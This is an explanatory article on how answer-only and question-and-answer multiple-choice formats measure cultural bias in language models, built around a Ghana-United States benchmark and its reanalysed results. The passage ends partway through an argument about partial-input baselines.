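# Answer-Only and Question-and-Answer Formats in Tests of Cultural Bias in Language Models

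## What each format shows the model and what it measures

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some countries supply far more of that text than others, so researchers test whether models favour the habits and objects of the countries that supply the most. Many of these tests are multiple-choice. The question-and-answer format shows the model a question with its candidate answers, while the answer-only format shows it just the candidate answers.

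The two formats can give different results about which culture a model favours. *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (Acquaye, An and Rudinger, 2024) tested both on the same items about Ghana and the United States. Most of the models chose Ghanaian and US answers about equally often when given no question, but favoured the US answers when given a culturally neutral one.

### The coin item

The paper takes its title from an item about where to save coins. The four options are a piggy bank, a susu box, a wishing well and an asanka, an earthenware bowl that Ghanaian cooks use for grinding. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline describes the susu box as a wooden container, sealed with glue, with a small slot for money. The word "susu" refers to the small sums that go into it ("small small moneys" in J-PAL's *Savings Account Labeling and Financial Literacy Training for Susu Customers*).

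| | Answer-only format | Question-and-answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Context | none | Saving medium for coins. |
| Question | none | Where will my kid put their coins in their room? |
| Options | (A) a piggy bank, (B) a susu box, (C) a wishing well, (D) an asanka | (A) a piggy bank, (B) a susu box, (C) a wishing well, (D) an asanka |
| Task | pick one | pick one |

The question in the right-hand column is an *unspecified question*, from which the researchers removed obvious signs of any particular culture. A *specified question* is the same question with a cultural marker added. In the Ghanaian version, which appears on the dataset's Hugging Face page, the child has "pesewas", Ghana's small coins, and in the US version the child has "pennies". Other items use a more explicit marker, such as the phrase "in Ghana". The dataset, *AMAMMERε*, takes its name from the Akan word for culture and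 has 175 items. Each item has an unspecified, a Ghanaian and a US version, all with the same options.

A *culture-correct answer* is one that members of a culture agree is right for the question. In the study by Acquaye and colleagues, volunteers from each country wrote answers, and volunteers then rated them from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The susu box averaged 5.0 among Ghanaians, as did the piggy bank among Americans. The *distractors* are answers that scored badly: the asanka among Ghanaians and the wishing well among Americans. A Ghanaian child could still own a piggy bank, because "correct" here means only that the group agreed on a typical answer.

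*Measured preference* is how often a model picks one culture's answers over another's under a stated format. Suppose a tester ran the coin item 100 times and got 45 piggy banks, 30 susu boxes, 15 asankas and 10 wishing wells (the figures are invented). The measured preference is then 45 to 30 in favour of the US answer. The *US share* expresses this as one number and leaves the distractors out:

US share = US culture-correct picks ÷ (US culture-correct picks + Ghanaian culture-correct picks)

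Here the US share is 45 ÷ 75, or 60%. A model that picked 18 piggy banks, 12 susu boxes and 70 distractors would also have a US share of 60%, even though it showed very little understanding of the item. The US share is therefore hard to interpret without the distractor rate.

A model that guessed blindly would pick each option 25% of the time and one of the two culture-correct answers 50% of the time. Its US share would average 50%, the same as that of a model with no cultural lean. A tester could distinguish the two only by how often they chose the distractors. These rates assume that the guessing model doesn't favour a particular letter. A model that always answered "A" would choose the piggy bank every time if the options stayed in the order above.

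### The two quantities in symbols

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, write *q* for the question and *C* for the set of choices. Let *a* be one answer in *C*, and count any line of context as part of *q*. Then:

- the answer-only format estimates P(a | C), the chance that the model picks *a* given the list;
- the question-and-answer format estimates P(a | C, q), the chance that it picks *a* given the list and the question.

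In practice, testers estimate both by counting picks over many items. Acquaye and colleagues ran their large language models at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random the output is, and at 0.1 a model gives nearly the same response every time. A result of 40% Ghanaian answers therefore mostly describes how a model's picks fall across the 175 items, and does not mean that the model would choose the susu box on four runs out of ten.

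There is no reason for the two probabilities to be equal. If a model's choices were perfectly coherent, the answer-only probability would be an average over all the questions that the list might belong to:

P(a | C) = Σ P(q′ | C) × P(a | C, q′)

where *q′* runs over the possible questions and each one counts in proportion to how well it fits the list. The real question is only one of them. Take the coin item and imagine, again with invented numbers, that just two questions fit the list equally well. One is "Where do children save coins?", to which the model answers piggy bank 70% of the time and susu box 30%. The other is "Which of these would you find in a Ghanaian home?", to which it answers susu box 60% of the time and asanka 40%. Averaged, the piggy bank gets 35% and the susu box 45%. The US share is 44% without the question and 70% with the question about saving coins, and the model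 has not changed its mind about anything.

Real models don't necessarily satisfy this equation, because nothing in training forces a model's response to a bare list of answers to be the exact average of its responses to full questions. That leaves even less reason to expect the answer-only and question-and-answer probabilities to match. They would have to match only if the question made no difference to which answer the model picked, which would be strange for a test question.

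P(a | C) is also more than noise. The answer-only format came into cultural testing from work on ordinary exams, where researchers use it as a *partial-input baseline*, withholding part of the input to see what a model can do without it. They call it "choices-only", "option-only" or, in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), the "blind condition". In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from exam questions, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 56% on a test of grade-school science.

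If a model scores high on an exam like that without seeing the question, the options may contain an *artefact*, a feature of wording or construction that lets a model pick an answer for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. The unspecified coin item has no single right answer, so the tester looks for a lean towards one country's answers. It is much less clear what such a lean, or the lack of one, would mean when the model has not seen the question.

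### Choosing from a list and scoring a string

The phrase "answer-only" can also describe a different measurement, in which the model picks nothing. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiply these probabilities along the phrase "a susu box" and the result is the probability of that whole string. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write this as a sum of logarithms, which comes to the same thing:

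log P(a) = Σ log P(each token of *a* | everything before it)

A tester can compute the probability a model assigns to each answer's wording and pick the most probable answer. If the question comes first, this probability is P(a | q), and researchers call the method cloze scoring or, as in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024), string scoring. If nothing comes first, it is P(a), the *answer prior*, which measures how probable the model finds the wording without the question. Neither format shows the model a list of options, and *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that their order therefore cannot matter under cloze scoring.

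The difference is serious for cultural items. "A piggy bank" is probably much more common in English text than "a susu box", so its string probability should be higher regardless of which the model would choose as a place for coins. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes this as a general fault of the method, because the score mixes how likely the words are as an answer with how likely they are as ordinary language. Corrections exist but have their own problems. Displaying the options in a list lets the model compare them directly, which reduces the problem, though common wording may still affect its choice.

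The choice of method can change conclusions. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models under two setups, one with cloze scoring and one with a displayed list, which ranked them in largely reverse order (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be a complete reversal). The setups also differed in how they averaged and rescaled the scores, so the difference in rankings cannot be attributed to the list alone.

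Cultural tests use both methods. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses string probabilities for models without instruction tuning and generated picks for instruction-tuned models. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) applies the Cultural Bias Score to Arabic and English. This score compares the probabilities of Arab and Western names, places and other entities as fillers for a blank in a sentence. Two papers can therefore both report that a model prefers Western answers even though they measured different things. Acquaye and colleagues measured picks from a displayed list, which is what "answer-only" means from here on. These picks are the main subject, and string probabilities matter where they might help explain them.

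### Preference and knowledge

When the child in the coin item has pesewas, the correct answer is B, the susu box, and the piggy bank is wrong. This version tests *cultural knowledge*, because one answer is right for a named or implied culture, and the score is accuracy. When the child has coins, both answers are good, so the item tests *cultural preference*, and the tester can only record which answer the model tends to pick.

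A knowledge question and a preference question can differ only in whether they name a country. BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge in different countries, names the country in its questions. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) uses a language model to delete the country's name and leave the rest of the question unchanged, which turns a knowledge item into a preference item. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) leaves out any clue to the user's background and observes which units or currency the model defaults to. *Location Not Found* (2026) likewise uses ambiguous questions that have a different valid answer in each locale. By contrast, *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tests knowledge of one culture and asks each of its 296 core items as both a multiple-choice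 question and an open one.

A test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Only an Arab entity fits the sentences in the Cultural Bias Score, so a Western entity is a wrong answer, even though the name sounds like a measure of preference.

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest definition of cultural preference bias, which is a systematic tendency to select some cultures' options more often than their fair share, and others' less often, when nothing in the prompt points to a culture. The paper distinguishes this bias from factual knowledge and from value alignment, which concerns whether a model's stated opinions match national surveys. Its benchmark has 304 country-neutral questions, each with four valid options drawn from a pool of 12 cultures, and the researchers rotate the order of the options. When shown the question with no other context, six recent models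 gave UK options 18% of selections and US options 17%, after correction for how often each culture appeared. Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria got 3% each, while an even spread would give each culture about 8%.

So the lean towards English-speaking countries in the question-and-answer format is not limited to the 2024 models. But when every option in a benchmark is valid, a model that guesses at random appears perfectly unbiased. Acquaye and colleagues can detect random guessing because their test includes invalid options, such as the asanka and the wishing well.

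Preference and knowledge are also hard to separate in practice. A model with no usable information about susu boxes will pick the piggy bank on the unspecified item, and the tester will record a preference for the US. The Ghanaian version provides a partial check, since a model that switches to the susu box when "pesewas" appears in the item has at least connected the two, though it may only be matching one Ghanaian word to another.

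Acquaye and colleagues treat the even split in the answer-only format as a control. It suggests to them that the wording of the Ghanaian answers does not make the models less likely to choose them, so the lean that appears when the question is added must be cultural. Other possible explanations are that the models infer a different question from the list, that familiar wording affects the two formats differently, or that the supposedly neutral question carries US associations. A more sceptical reading is that neither format reveals a stable preference, because both use a *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one listed option and cannot abstain, name several or write its own answer.

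## The Ghana–United States experiment that used both formats

The size of the gap that Acquaye and colleagues found between the formats depends on how they chose the items and counted the answers picked. They suspected that the usual tests of common sense have a Western bias, because researchers who know Western cultures best wrote most of them. Such a test marks one answer as correct, so a Ghanaian who gives an answer that makes sense in Ghana may get no credit. The team therefore needed questions that people within each country would answer alike but Ghanaians and Americans would answer differently.

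### How the researchers built the items

The first author, who is Ghanaian, picked 200 questions from existing benchmarks, expecting Ghanaians to dispute the official answers. Of these, 77 came from CommonsenseQA, which tests general common sense, 53 from Social IQa, which covers social situations, and 70 from PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks. The results therefore apply to questions on which Ghanaians and Americans probably differ, and do not measure how often a Ghanaian user would get an American answer in ordinary use.

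The researchers gave each question a line of context and rewrote it in unspecified, Ghanaian and US versions. They used "he" or "she" in the Ghanaian versions and gender-neutral terms in the US ones, because early feedback suggested that neutral pronouns might confuse Ghanaian readers. The Ghanaian and US versions of a question can therefore differ in gendered wording as well as in the cultural marker.

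The major crowdsourcing platforms were not accessible in Ghana, so the researchers recruited 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers through social media and emails to institutions. Volunteers first wrote a correct answer and a tempting wrong answer to each question, and commented on its wording. Their comments led the researchers to add 25 questions, for a total of 225. The researchers then edited the answers for grammar and a uniform style, and sometimes included part of the question in them.

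Next, volunteers rated the answers on the 5-point scale. Raters ranked the answers fairly consistently, with an average correlation between two raters of 0.72 in the US group and 0.67 in the Ghanaian group (1 would mean identical rankings). The researchers took the best-rated and worst-rated answers from each country. If the two countries' best-rated answers were too similar, they went down the ratings until they found answers that contrasted. A culture-correct answer may therefore be a country's second choice or lower.

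In the last stage, which guards against that problem, four to seven volunteers from each country saw the question with all four answers and picked the best one for their own culture. An item stayed in the test only if at least three-quarters of them picked the answer already chosen as correct. Fifty items failed, which left 175, or 525 questions across the three versions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 among Ghanaians and 0.86 among Americans.

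Most Ghanaian volunteers preferred the Ghanaian answer even when they were also shown the American one, but they were answering for their own culture. The paper reports no human results for the unspecified questions or the bare lists of answers, so nobody knows how people would split in the two conditions that the comparison depends on. The volunteers were also mostly young, with many of the Ghanaians from Greater Accra and many of the Americans from the Northeast.

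### Models, prompts and answer lists

The researchers tested eight models. They first trained two small, older models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, on the three source benchmarks. The other six are large language models from 2023 and 2024 that received no extra training: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 70 billion, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

The large models received three prompts. Prompt 1 asks for the answer that best fits the context and warns that several options might be correct. Prompt 2 adds a slot for a particular setting. Prompt 3 also has a slot for a culture, and asks the model to answer as a member of it. The paper states that the answer-only prompts did not refer to any particular group, but it doesn't print them separately. If the researchers reused Prompt 1, they asked the models to choose the answer that best fit a context without providing one.

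The team also varied the list of answers. The full list has four options, with a correct answer and a distractor from each country. A shorter list has only the two correct answers. Two other lists each have one country's correct answer and its distractor.

The answer-only format used only the four-answer list. Running the two-answer list without a question would have given the cleanest comparison, because there would have been no distractors to complicate the count and an even split would have been 50% for each country.

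### The results in both formats

The table gives the percentage of picks that went to each kind of answer, rounded to one decimal place. The question-and-answer columns use the unspecified questions, and "GH" stands for Ghana.

| Model | Answer-only: GH | US | GH distractor | US distractor | Question-and-answer: GH | US | GH distractor | US distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 31.4 | 32.6 | 17.1 | 18.9 | 32.0 | 45.1 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
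| RoBERTa-base | 25.1 | 35.4 | 18.3 | 21.1 | 30.3 | 51.4 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 29.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 20.3 | 36.8 | 44.4 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 32.6 | 30.9 | 21.2 | 15.3 | 30.1 | 52.0 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama2-70B | 40.5 | 39.1 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 41.8 | 41.6 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 23.4 | 68.6 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 34.9 | 33.3 | 16.6 | 15.2 | 28.0 | 57.1 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
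| Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 30.7 | 60.2 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

Llama3-70B's choices changed the most between the two formats. Without a question, it picked Ghanaian answers 41.8% of the time and US answers 41.6%. With a question, it picked Ghanaian answers 23.4% of the time and US answers 68.6%.

The other five large models also went from a slight Ghanaian lead to a US lead. RoBERTa-base was the exception to the even split, favouring US answers by about 10 points even without the question.

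Even without a question, every model picked the culture-correct answers more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Llama2-7B did so only 55% of the time, so its answer-only picks may be mostly guesswork. Llama3-70B reached 83%, so it could evidently tell most of the good answers from the bad ones. An even split from Llama3-70B is therefore more informative than one from Llama2-7B.

### How falling distractor picks inflate the US gain

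Adding the question supplied the context for the answers, so the models picked fewer distractors. It also changed how they divided the remaining picks between the two countries. The rise in US picks combines both effects, but only the second is a change in cultural preference.

The US share separates them. The paper doesn't report it, but it follows from the percentages above, taken to two decimals. For Llama3-70B in the answer-only format:

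US share = 41.58 ÷ (41.58 + 41.77) = 49.9%

With the question, it is 68.57 ÷ (68.57 + 23.43), or 74.5%. The next table gives the same calculation for every model, along with the US lead, which is the percentage of US picks minus the percentage of Ghanaian picks. Standard errors, explained below, are in brackets. All these figures are new calculations from the published percentages.

| Model | US share, answer-only | US share, question-and-answer | Change in share (points) | US lead, answer-only | US lead, question-and-answer |
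|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.9% | 58.5% | +7.6 | +1.1 (6.0) | +13.1 (6.6) |
| RoBERTa-base | 58.5% | 62.9% | +4.4 | +10.3 (5.8) | +21.1 (6.6) |
| Llama2-7B | 45.5% | 54.7% | +9.2 | −5.0 (5.6) | +7.6 (6.8) |
| Llama2-13B | 48.6% | 63.4% | +14.7 | −1.7 (6.0) | +21.9 (6.6) |
| Llama2-70B | 49.2% | 66.5% | +17.3 | −1.3 (6.7) | +29.5 (6.8) |
| Llama3-70B | 49.9% | 74.5% | +24.6 | −0.2 (6.9) | +45.1 (6.4) |
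| Gemma-7B | 48.9% | 67.1% | +18.2 | −1.5 (6.2) | +29.1 (6.6) |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 66.3% | +17.7 | −2.1 (6.5) | +29.5 (6.9) |

Llama2-7B shows how misleading the raw gain can be. Its US picks rose by 19.5 points, but its Ghanaian picks rose too, by 6.9 points. Both could rise because its distractor picks fell from 45% to 19%. Suppose the question had only steered the model away from distractors and had left the split between the two countries alone. Culture-correct picks would still have risen to 81.15% of the total, and US answers would have received 45.5% of those:

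0.455 × 81.15 = 36.9%

That is 12 points above the original 24.9%. The other 7.5 points of the gain reflect a change in how the model divided its picks between the countries. By the same calculation, about 4 of Llama3-70B's 27 points come from the fall in distractor picks and about 23 from the change in split.

Looking only at US picks also distorts comparisons between models. The US share rose by 9 points in Llama2-7B and 17 points in Llama2-70B, but US picks rose by about 20 points in both, which makes the question seem to affect the two models equally.

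The US share also has a weakness, because it is accurate only if the distractors reduce picks of both countries' answers in the same proportion. The two-answer runs, in which the researchers removed the distractors from the list, provide a check. Llama3-70B picked the US answer 74% of the time from two answers, and its US share from four was 74.5%. The two figures also agree to within 2 points for BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. They are further apart for Llama2-70B (63% against 66.5%), Llama2-7B (49% against 54.7%) and Gemma-7B (60% against 67.1%). The US share is therefore a fair summary for most of the models when there is a question, but no similar check exists for the answer-only format.

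### Whether the preference reversed

Adding the question moved the nominal lead from Ghanaian to US answers in all six large models. The Ghanaian leads were too small to establish a real preference that the question could have reversed. The largest was 5 points, in Llama2-7B, and the one in Llama3-70B was a fifth of a point.

With only 175 items, leads of that size could easily come from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the researchers could have asked. The standard error then estimates how much a result would vary from one sample of questions to another.

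The two percentages come from the same set of picks, so they aren't independent: a pick that goes to Ghana cannot go to the US. Election polls have the same problem with the gap between two candidates. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, give the formula for that case:

standard error = √( [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] ÷ n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of picks that went to the two countries' answers, and n is the number of items. For Llama3-70B without the question:

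√( [0.4177 + 0.4158 − (0.0019)²] ÷ 175 ) = 0.069, or 6.9 points

Researchers usually treat a lead as more than chance only when it is at least about twice its standard error. The answer-only standard errors range from 5.6 to 6.9 points, and every Ghanaian lead is smaller than its standard error. RoBERTa-base's US lead is also below the threshold, at 1.8 times its standard error.

Each large model answered the 175 questions under three prompts, giving 525 answers. Miller explains that several answers to the same question are not independent observations. A model that prefers the susu box under one prompt will probably prefer it under the next. The true standard error therefore lies between the values for 175 and 525 independent items. Even with 525 independent items, the standard errors would be between 3 and 4 points, and none of the Ghanaian leads would reach twice its standard error.

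All six leads point the same way, but they are not independent, because the six models answered the same 175 items and four of them belong to the Llama family. A few items with an unusually attractive Ghanaian answer could have shifted all six results in the same direction.

The US leads are much stronger in the question-and-answer format, at between 3 and 7 times their standard errors in five of the six large models. The exception is again Llama2-7B, whose US lead of 7.6 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of 6.8, so it has no clear preference in either format. It also picked the Ghanaian answer 51% of the time in the two-answer runs. Acquaye and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "uniformly" prefer US answers, which is too strong given Llama2-7B's results.

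The data support a shift from no clear preference to a US preference in five of the six large models, but do not establish a reversal in any of them.

"No clear preference" is also a weaker claim than "no preference". The 95% margin for Llama3-70B's answer-only lead is about 13.5 points either way, so this experiment would probably not detect a real lean of 10 points towards either country. The even split therefore doesn't prove that the answers themselves are balanced.

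A better analysis would compare the two formats item by item. Miller recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two formats. Llama2-7B's US lead changed by 12.6 points between the formats. If the two runs were unrelated, the standard error of that change would be 8.8 points, and the change could be due to chance. If the scores on individual items had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and the change would just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper reports only totals, so readers can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth, or which items switched from a Ghanaian answer to an American one.

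### Questions with a cultural marker

The researchers also ran the specified questions. This table gives accuracy with the four-answer list.

| Model | Ghanaian questions | US questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34% | 44% |
| RoBERTa-base | 33% | 52% |
| Llama2-7B | 38% | 53% |
| Llama2-13B | 42% | 54% |
| Llama2-70B | 55% | 67% |
| Llama3-70B | 60% | 77% |
| Gemma-7B | 50% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 65% |

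Every model did better on the US questions, but the larger models responded to the markers. Llama3-70B picked the Ghanaian answer for 18% of US questions and 60% of Ghanaian ones, although the options were the same.

Its results on the unspecified questions were much closer to those on the US questions than to those on the Ghanaian questions. The US share was 35% with a Ghanaian marker, 74.5% with no marker and 81% with a US marker. In five of the six large models, again all but Llama2-7B, the unspecified result was at least three-quarters of the way from the Ghanaian result to the US one.

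Ignorance of Ghanaian life probably explains only part of Llama3-70B's errors. When the researchers took the US answers out of the list, it picked the correct Ghanaian answer over the Ghanaian distractor 88% of the time. With the US answers included, it picked the correct answer 60% of the time and the US answer 33% of the time. The 88% may overstate what the model knows, because someone who had never heard of a susu box could still guess that a box is a better place for coins than an asanka.

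One Ghanaian item asks how Kojo can make Bronya, the Ghanaian Christmas, feel more magical for his family. The Ghanaian answer is plenty of food, drinks and games, and the American one is a decorated tree with presents. Llama3-70B evidently recognized that Bronya meant Christmas, but it picked the tree, explaining that this would create a festive atmosphere for the season. Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B picked the Ghanaian answer, but their explanations showed little knowledge of Ghanaian Christmas. A correct pick on one of these items is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the custom.

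Accuracy also depended on the instructions. Under Prompt 1, which names no culture, Llama3-70B answered 97 of the 175 Ghanaian questions correctly (55%) and 130 of the US ones (74%). If its overall figures of 60% and 77% are plain averages over the three prompts, it must have averaged about 62% and 78% on the other two. Some of its apparent skill at reading cultural markers may therefore come from prompts that named the setting or the culture.

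Only the Prompt 1 results are broken down by topic. The gap was widest for architecture and housing, where the model got 16 of 19 US questions right and 8 of 19 Ghanaian ones. For geography, it got 7 of 9 right for both countries. The numbers are too small to rank the topics, and 118 of the 175 items fall under social customs and lifestyle.

### Option order, pooling and temperature

The paper does not say whether the researchers shuffled the options before showing them to the models. The American answer comes first in both the coin item and the Bronya item, while the Ghanaian answer is second in one and third in the other. Two items are too few to establish a pattern. If American answers tended to come first, a model that often picks "A" regardless of content would appear to favor American answers more than it does.

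A fixed habit of that kind couldn't explain the gap between the formats, because it would affect both equally. But a model may rely on position more when it has less information. In the answer-only format, a habit of picking "A" could then hide a real preference for Ghanaian answers, or a habit of picking a later letter could hide a preference for American ones.

*Fluent but Foreign* (2025), a study of whether regional language models fit their own cultures, controlled for this in one of its tests by asking each question in all 24 possible orders, five times per order. In all but one task, it also counted invalid replies as incorrect.

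Acquaye and colleagues don't explain how they combined the three prompts or what they did with invalid replies. To two decimals, Llama3-70B's question-and-answer percentages match 123, 360, 28 and 14 picks out of 525, which is 175 items times three prompts. So the researchers probably gave the prompts equal weight, and the model probably gave no invalid replies in that format.

Several other rows, including Llama3-70B's answer-only row, have percentages that don't correspond to whole numbers of items out of 525. The four percentages in every row still add up to 100, apart from rounding. Dropping a few invalid replies from the total would produce this pattern, but so could other ways of averaging. Dropped replies would matter if a model gave more invalid ones without a question, because the two formats would then cover slightly different sets of items.

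The low temperature may also have biased the results. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and gives an example in which a model's true average of 67% becomes 75% at a temperature of zero.

Something similar could happen with cultural preference. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would pick the piggy bank 55% of the time and the susu box 45%, and that a single token decides the pick. The temperature of 0.1 used for the large models raises the ratio between the two to the tenth power, so the model would pick the piggy bank about 88% of the time. A US share of 74.5% therefore means that the American answer was the more likely one on roughly three-quarters of the items, but the margin on each could have been large or small.

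### Evidence from newer models

No rerun of AMAMMERε on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, in either format. The closest recent work is the 12-culture benchmark by Arora and colleagues, in which the models also favoured UK and US options. The six models tested include DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which is a later model from the same family as the one with the largest shift in the Ghana–US study.

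Arora and colleagues also tested how the models responded to cultural cues. When the prompt gave the user's location, the models picked the option for that location's culture 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding a request for a locally appropriate choice raised the range to 50% to 66%. But the gap between well-represented cultures, such as the UK and the US, and poorly represented ones, such as Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria, grew in all six models. Cues also helped in the Ghana–US study, where the models again remained more accurate for the better-represented culture.

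Another recent result, however, is a reason not to assume that every newer model leans American on every kind of task. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* measured how often a model changed its answer on a subjective matter when the user added a phrase such as "I am from [country]". Few changes would suggest that the model's default answers already suited that culture. The US was not the closest culture to any model's default answers, and it was the furthest from Qwen-32B's. The margins of error were wide, and the paper treats these figures as trends.

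Neither of these studies can show whether the gap between the formats persists. Every condition in the 12-culture benchmark includes the question, and the other study compares conversations with and without cultural cues. The evidence for the even split without a question therefore comes only from eight models from 2024 and earlier.

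## The view that answer-only results are a control

Acquaye and colleagues ran the answer-only format to check whether writing style could explain their main finding. Ghanaian volunteers wrote the Ghanaian answers and American volunteers wrote the American ones, so any difference in how the two groups write would coincide with the difference in culture. A model might then pick American answers because of their phrasing rather than what they say about how children save money.

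This is a realistic worry. In HellaSwag, a commonsense test, people wrote the correct answers and models wrote the wrong ones. When Balepur and colleagues withheld the questions, Llama 2 still picked the correct answer 58.5% of the time, and they suspect that the difference in style helped. To prevent something similar, the Ghana–US team edited its answers by removing personal names, making the answers to a question start in the same way (with a verb, for instance), aligning the tenses and adding missing "a"s or "an"s.

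The answer-only runs then test whether any such problem remained. If the wording of the Ghanaian answers made the models less likely to pick them, this should show up in both formats, because the wording is the same. But without a question, most of the models picked the two countries' answers about equally often. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that there is "nothing intrinsic about the Ghanaian correct answers that the model dislikes" and attribute the disparities in the other conditions to "substantive cultural factors, not procedural or stylistic artifacts".

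A strength of the design is that any feature of the answers alone, such as their length, their grammar or an unfamiliar word like "susu", is present in both formats. It is hard to attribute the US lead to a feature that had no visible effect when the models were given only the answers.

The weak point is the last step of the argument, from "the answers alone don't cause the lean" to "culture causes it". That step works only if culture is the only thing that adding a question could bring in.

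### Hypothesis-only baselines

The idea comes from research on natural language inference, a task that many researchers in the 2010s regarded as central to language understanding. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The instructions for one large dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the claim that the dogs are sitting on a couch, and leaves open whether they are chasing a stick.

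Crowd workers built SNLI by writing one hypothesis of each kind for every photo caption. The label describes how the caption and hypothesis relate, so nobody should be able to work it out from the hypothesis alone.

In 2018, two teams found that a simple program could often choose the correct label from the hypothesis alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. It got 69% of the SNLI test right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label (the majority baseline). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67% with a simpler classifier. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the two teams' classifiers got 56% and 54%, against a majority baseline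 of about 35%.

The classifiers had learned the crowd workers' habits. Poliak and colleagues counted 108 hypotheses containing "sleeping", and 88% of them were contradictions. Most of the photos showed people doing something, so an easy way to contradict a caption was to write that the person was asleep. All 52 hypotheses containing "nobody" were contradictions.

The baseline beat the majority guess on six of the ten datasets tested. Some of that success came from ordinary knowledge about the world rather than from careless writing. In one dataset, for example, it correctly guessed that experts are sentient and that a campaign isn't.

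The same fault can be worse in newer datasets. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that the SNLI crowd workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the human ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

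Rachel Rudinger co-wrote both the 2018 paper by Poliak and colleagues and the Ghana–US study, which cites the earlier paper as the basis for its answer-only runs. The 2018 classifiers learned from labelled examples, so they could pick up any pattern that predicted the label. But the large language models in the Ghana–US study received no such training and were not told which country each answer came from. Their picks show whether they already lean towards one country's answers, not whether the two sets of answers look alike. A classifier trained to sort the answers by country might do very well, if only from words like "susu" and "asanka". The even split suggests that the models did not act on such differences when given the answers alone.

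### Artefacts that only the full input reveals

Acquaye and colleagues draw their conclusions from a baseline that found almost nothing, which is riskier than drawing them from baselines that succeeded, as in the 2018 papers. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed why in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, where they built datasets with an obvious flaw that a partial-input baseline can't detect.

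In their first dataset, they copied every SNLI example three times and gave each copy a different label. They then replaced each premise with the label, so the premise for an entailment was just the word "Entailment". A hypothesis-only model is given three identical sentences with three different labels and can't do better than chance, while a model given both parts can simply copy the answer from the premise.

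A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so the second dataset hides the label from both. Each premise gets one of three code words (A, C or E), and each hypothesis gets one of three others (B, D or F). The label depends on the pair:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
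| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone carries no information about the label, but the two together determine it. A model could get a perfect score on this dataset without understanding a single sentence, and neither partial-input baseline would reveal the problem.

Feng and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem in the real SNLI data. Their hypothesis-only model got 70.1% right. When a model could also see the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

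One of these examples has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." The last noun of its premise is "camera", from which a human reader can infer very little. But children near a camera in the training data were often smiling at it, so "camera" and "crying" together suggested a contradiction, though neither word would have been enough alone.

The same thing could happen in a cultural test. Suppose the question in the coin item had been "Which bank will my kid use for their coins?" The piggy bank now shares a word with the question and the susu box doesn't, so a model that only matched words would pick the piggy bank. The list of answers hasn't changed, so any answer-only test would give the same result as before and couldn't detect the flaw in the question.

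A simple sum shows where the problem lies. Suppose that a model's lean towards the US answer has two parts:

lean with the question = (appeal of the US answer − appeal of the Ghanaian answer) + (fit of the US answer to the question − fit of the Ghanaian answer)

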